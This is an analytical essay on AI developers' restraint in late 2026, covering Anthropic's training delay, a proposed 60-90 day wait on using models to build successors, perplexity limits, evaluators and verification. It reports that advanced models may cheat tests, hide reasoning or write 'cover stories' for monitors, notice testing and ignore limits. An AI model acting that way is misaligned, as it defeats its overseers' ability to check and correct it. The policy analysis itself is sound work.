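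Anthropic is using the delay to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These changes make Anthropic's stated reason for the delay more credible, because moving senior researchers off capabilities work would be a large sacrifice to make just to disguise a missed deadline.

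Some critics doubted Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. One wrote on X that the company had missed its schedule by six weeks and presented the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The prospectus provides some evidence against this, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It therefore didn't invent the security reason for the November essay, though it could still have had other reasons for being late.

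Amodei also said that Anthropic had put off general releases until it got better at detecting misuse. Scripps News reports a pause in releasing new advanced models, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause affects only some of them. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the essay, so the pause either started after that release or has exceptions.

**The 14-day wait** is the only measure in the table that directly limits how a finished model can help build its successor. Anthropic calls it an experiment, and Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait also conflicts with what Anthropic told investors. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core business plan is for AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails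 at this.

### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said these models were far more powerful than any on sale, and that staff had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

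One concern is that a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat. More capable models are better at cheating. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a model could pass a safety test because it had fooled the testers.

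Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Another option, according to Business Today, was to give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and some said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility begins in training and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Neither published reply disputes that the unreleased models are much stronger. IBTimes UK notes that the report contains no response from executives to the charge about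 profits.

The account is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but it doesn't show how common each view is. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, some of them may not be employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The models were also still unreleased, so they were describing what they feared executives would do. Others raised concerns under their own names. Altman had already said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

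### Why withholding a release isn't enough

An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Criminals can't use an unreleased model through the company's products, but staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and operate other systems. An agent that ignores its limits could damage those systems or reach outside ones, and hackers could steal the weights. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

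A withheld model can also speed up the next one. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 June. If its researchers had to wait 14 days before using the model to improve future ones, they could start on 15 March, 11 weeks before the public release. With the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, they would have about a month before the release, and with a 90-day wait only two days. If the company never released the model, its researchers could keep using it indefinitely after the wait.

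Keeping models internal also creates safety risks. Anthropic warned investors that it might not discover some of a model's abilities until after release, according to The New Republic. Society can't learn from a model it never sees, and rivals can't respond to it, which is the problem with secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But releasing a model that its developer can't control would be a reckless way to find its faults. Outside evaluators could find some of those faults if developers gave them access to internal models.

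Stopping internal use would also slow development. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company's engineers would have to go back to an older model or do much more of the work by hand. A company could accept that for a few models it considered especially dangerous, but it would be harder to accept for every new model while rivals used theirs.

### Whether competition caused the haste

The best evidence that competition makes developers hurry comes from people who work for them. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in a statement attached to the July letter that the pace of AI pressures companies "to cut corners on safety". The people who spoke to the Financial Times gave the same explanation for shorter tests. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could worsen AI's risks. But executives who want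 industry-wide rules also have a reason to blame the industry for their own choices.

The timing of releases also suggests competition. On 22 September, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. If each company launched 12 models a year on random working days, they would launch on the same day about once every two years, but launches minutes apart would be far rarer. OpenAI probably timed its announcement to compete with Anthropic's. It could have finished its tests weeks earlier and waited, so the timing doesn't show that it rushed them.

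Google's response to ChatGPT comes closer to a real test, because we can compare the same company before and after a rival's launch. Google announced LaMDA, the language model behind the first version of Bard, in 2021. It kept LaMDA from most of the public for well over a year, then opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Competition had changed much more than the technology in that time. However, ChatGPT also showed Google that the public wanted chatbots and would forgive their mistakes, which might have persuaded even a company with no rival to release one.

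Developers would have reasons to hurry even without rivals. A monopolist with large fixed costs also wants revenue early. Some executives believe that each month of delay leads to deaths that AI could prevent, and OpenAI has long argued that society learns from gradual releases. Companies may also spend less time on testing because they have automated it or because a new model is only a small update.

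Minor updates could make average testing times misleading. Suppose a developer always tests major models for 40 days and minor updates for 10. In quiet periods it releases five of each, so the average test lasts 25 days. When rivals are active, it releases two major models and eight minor updates, and the average falls to 16 days. An outsider might conclude that competition had cut testing by more than a third, although the developer tested each kind of release for no less time than before.

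A fair comparison would need to match models of similar size and novelty, then compare how thoroughly the same developer tested them when a rival's launch was near and when it wasn't. It would need to count hours of human testing and automated runs, not just calendar days, as well as the problems that testers found and those that users found later. It would also need the planned release date, to show whether the developer moved it after hearing about a rival. Most of this information exists only inside the companies, where embedded evaluators could collect it.

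Developers' restraint in 2026 is just as hard to explain. Siegler lists several possible motives besides fear of the models: to slow runaway spending before a stock market listing, to cope with a chip shortage, or to shut out smaller rivals. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. The government's role in the Mythos and GPT-5.6 delays fits the last of these.

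A company's behaviour can help distinguish some of its possible motives. A company that was only short of chips would release its model once it had more, whatever the safety tests showed. A company that only wanted good publicity before its listing would have less reason to hold back afterwards. Anthropic postponed its training before the listing and hadn't ended the delay by 30 November, so January will be a better test. If its security and alignment work isn't finished by then, starting training on schedule would cast doubt on its stated reason, while waiting longer would support it.

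## Whether one developer's restraint can last

A developer that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. If it is three months ahead and delays twice by six weeks, a rival that kept its pace will have caught up. From then on the rival sets the speed, so further delays do not slow the frontier unless they lead others to slow down.

### How long a lead lasts

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, at 154. In September 2026 the highest score was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra led for ten weeks at most, because Anthropic released the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, the top score rose by about one point every 24 days, so Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 equalled about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

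Which model leads also depends on the index. Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in mid-November, but Google claimed that Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on the same firm's coding-agent index, Freedom Bunker reports.

Some public scores suggest that American companies' lead over Chinese ones is shorter than Amodei's 6 to 12 months. Hot Air points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two months after Astra's launch. But OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparing public models understates their lead.

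Anthropic may have overestimated its lead. It said in June that other companies could have models as capable as Claude Mythos within six to 12 months, according to EM360Tech. About three months later, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. If the two models have similar cyber abilities, OpenAI caught up in about half the shortest time Anthropic had estimated.

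The table compares these leads with Anthropic's six-week training delay and with a 90-day delay. It counts Amodei's "few months" for the gap between leading American companies as three months.

| Lead | Length | Share lost in six weeks | Share lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 (ECI) | About 7 weeks | Almost 90% | All |
| GPT-6 Astra over Kimi K3.1 Pro (Respan Index) | About 9 weeks | 68% | All |
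| One American leader over the next | 3 months | 46% | Almost all |
| American over Chinese companies, low estimate | 6 months | 23% | 49% |
| American over Chinese companies, high estimate | 12 months | 12% | 25% |

By Amodei's figures, Anthropic alone could delay the frontier by about three months in total, and all American developers together could delay it by 6 to 12 months.

### What rivals did when one slowed down

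Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support after Amodei's September essay. Altman also matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. A company gives up less by keeping that promise than by delaying a model, since evaluators take up staff time and see company secrets but don't hold up its release.

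Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement." Releases are an imperfect sign of how fast Google is developing AI, because it may have trained those models months earlier. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept launching frontier models while they slowed other work.

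OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing shared limits rather than matching the delay.

The response from China was hostile. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Two days before the essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions had published a five-stage road map to AI that improves the methods for building its own successors. Hot Air cites all this as proof that China won't slow down, but also notes that China's own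 AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend toward such AI.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability levels that none of them will pass until safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues for measuring those levels partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

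A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The test looks at the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better.

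The next table converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token, assuming that the company uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
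| A model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki expects models in the last row to be harder to audit and better at noticing when someone is testing them. Under his plan, developers might have to find a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning before passing the first limit. But he did not set that limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

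A developer can track perplexity during training and stop before it reaches a set limit, whereas many dangerous abilities become clear only when someone tests the finished model. A perplexity limit also accounts for gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. But nobody can predict which abilities a given score will bring, so a limit of 0.70 could be too strict or far too loose.

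Perplexity also misses much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which taught models to reason, so a perplexity limit at GPT-4's level would have done little to stop it. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

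Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because it is the loss per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one company's software splits it into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but a model trained on text similar to the passage would still have an advantage. OpenAI's figures come from a held-out sample of its own code, which outsiders can't check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no comparable figures from other developers are available.

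### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei wants a law that makes a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and alignment and security work would probably be exempt. He compares the law to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction.

A 90-day wait usually delays progress by much less than 90 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.7 times as fast. The wait then costs only the difference:

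90 × (1 − 1.5/1.7) = about 11 days

If the new model would triple the speed of research, the loss rises to 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect while models improve gradually, but a large effect if AI research starts to accelerate uncontrollably, which is when Amodei most wants it to work.

A developer could weaken it by releasing many small improvements internally, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The developer could also stretch the exemption, since better tools for alignment research often help with capability research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier proposed company speed limits with an exception for a developer about to fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. When companies are only a few months apart, that exception could apply almost immediately.

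In June Willison shared AI researcher Jeremy Howard's very different rule. The company with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. The frontier could still advance, because a rival using the leader's model might overtake the leader, though Howard claims this is impossible "by definition". The rule would narrow the leader's advantage, which Howard wants because he opposes slowing down and prefers to spread access widely.

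### Evaluators, a power to block, and a standards body

Amodei models **embedded evaluators** on bank supervision, in which officials work inside a bank and see its records. The evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. They would be well placed to notice a company secretly using a model, but they could stop it only if they had legal powers or could alert someone who did. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

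**The power to block** models would go further. Before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, a company would have to assess its risks, and a government agency or licensed tester would examine it. The agency could forbid release, internal use or further training. It could also set safety requirements for each capability threshold and stop models that failed to meet those requirements, even if they posed no immediate danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and suggests giving the job to the AI body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

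Such an agency would need to judge a model before anyone had trained it, using the company's own forecasts and tests of smaller models. Companies could also write reports that met the rules but revealed little. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

The law would also need to define a frontier model. According to Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A low threshold could burden smaller companies, despite Amodei's assurance that the rules are for frontier developers. But a high one soon goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations to train today will need only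 10^26 in about two years.

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler reports that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Common tests would make companies' safety claims easier to compare and spare each company from designing its own. But if membership were voluntary, a developer that expected to fail could stay out. A body that depended on its members for money and access might also hesitate to fail them.

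### Agreements between competitors

Unlike Anthropic's proposal, which relies on law, OpenAI's relies on agreement between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman named nobody to verify the limits and proposed no penalty for breaking them. Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts what rivals may agree to do.

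In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between rivals to hold back better products could break this law even if its purpose were public safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court said that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress.

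Developers have more freedom to agree on how to test a model than on when to release it or how capable it may be. Each can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did. But in June, according to Fortune, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-funded frontier developers in different countries stopped on the same terms. That kind of agreement is the most likely to need legal protection. A federal law, unlike a president's informal approval, could grant an exemption or impose the limit directly.

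Companies would struggle to agree even without this problem. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one.

### Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic accepts that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. It offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The comparison is loose because the chips that train a model can also serve customers, so counting chips doesn't show how a company uses them.

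An inspector could look for a large number of chips working together for weeks, then ask the company to account for them. Such training runs become harder to detect as algorithms improve. If training a model takes 30,000 chips this year and algorithms become three times as efficient, training an equally capable model next year will take only 10,000, which are easier to hide among ordinary work.

Secret internal use is even harder to detect. A company that broke a 90-day wait would not release anything or need an unusual amount of power. The evidence would be in its access records and research code, which an embedded evaluator could inspect but a foreign government could not. Both OpenAI's limits and Amodei's wait would therefore depend on evaluators having good access.

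Amodei admitted in September that democratic governments would struggle to verify compliance by authoritarian states, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports. He wants to slow China by other means and supports three bills in Congress to tighten controls on chips. Hot Air replies that Chinese developers can increasingly get similar computing power without Nvidia. It adds that many American companies already depend on Chinese open-weight models, which can be 30 times cheaper. An American law could not recall copies of these models already downloaded.

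### The accord, the talks with China and binding law

Nothing in force in early December 2026 limits how fast an American company may improve its models. The White House accord of 29 September came closest, but it is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would risk little beyond its reputation. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each of the six companies that signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Altman says the signatories also agreed to develop safety standards, and he wants to use that process to discuss perplexity.

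After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to begin a dialogue on advanced AI. Reuters reported that they planned another exchange by November. Amodei praised the incident channel in his November essay. It could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what AI systems either country trains.

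Congress hasn't turned Amodei's five principles into law, and they would need far more detail before it could. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the prospects for regulation. But Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would face the same obstacle.

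California already requires frontier companies to publish safety frameworks, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January. Neither law limits the pace of AI development. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm it negligently causes.

### Whether restraint spreads or changes who leads

Amodei describes how a careful company can influence its rivals. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

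Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem like a good fit, which could give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. Even if every candidate is sincere, the method probably works better for evaluators or published frameworks than for giving up months of progress.

Recent events offer better evidence that restraint can last. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back Mythos, yet in mid-November they still had the top two models on both Epoch's and Artificial Analysis's overall indexes. Both companies slowed down for a few weeks without falling far behind. If Alberto is right that other companies will find it hard to catch these two, a limit shared by just those two could slow most of the frontier. In Gan's model, rivals also respond to one company's restraint with some of their own.

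Google is the clearest reason to doubt that such restraint can last. It released four models in about five weeks, one of them with a claim to first place in coding, which suggests that it could take the lead if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed for longer. Google would then set the pace without having made a comparable sacrifice, and the world would have gained only a few months.

Restraint also becomes harder to sustain as AI gets better at research. If each 90-day wait set Anthropic back 11 days, a three-month lead would last about eight generations of models, but if each wait set it back 45 days, the lead would be gone after two. Anthropic could easily follow its rule while the rule made little difference, but could lose its lead once the rule mattered.

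If a rival delayed its own training because Anthropic had done so, with no incident or government order prompting the delay, that would be strong evidence that restraint spreads even when it requires sacrifice. OpenAI's pauses don't meet that standard because they followed its own security failures.
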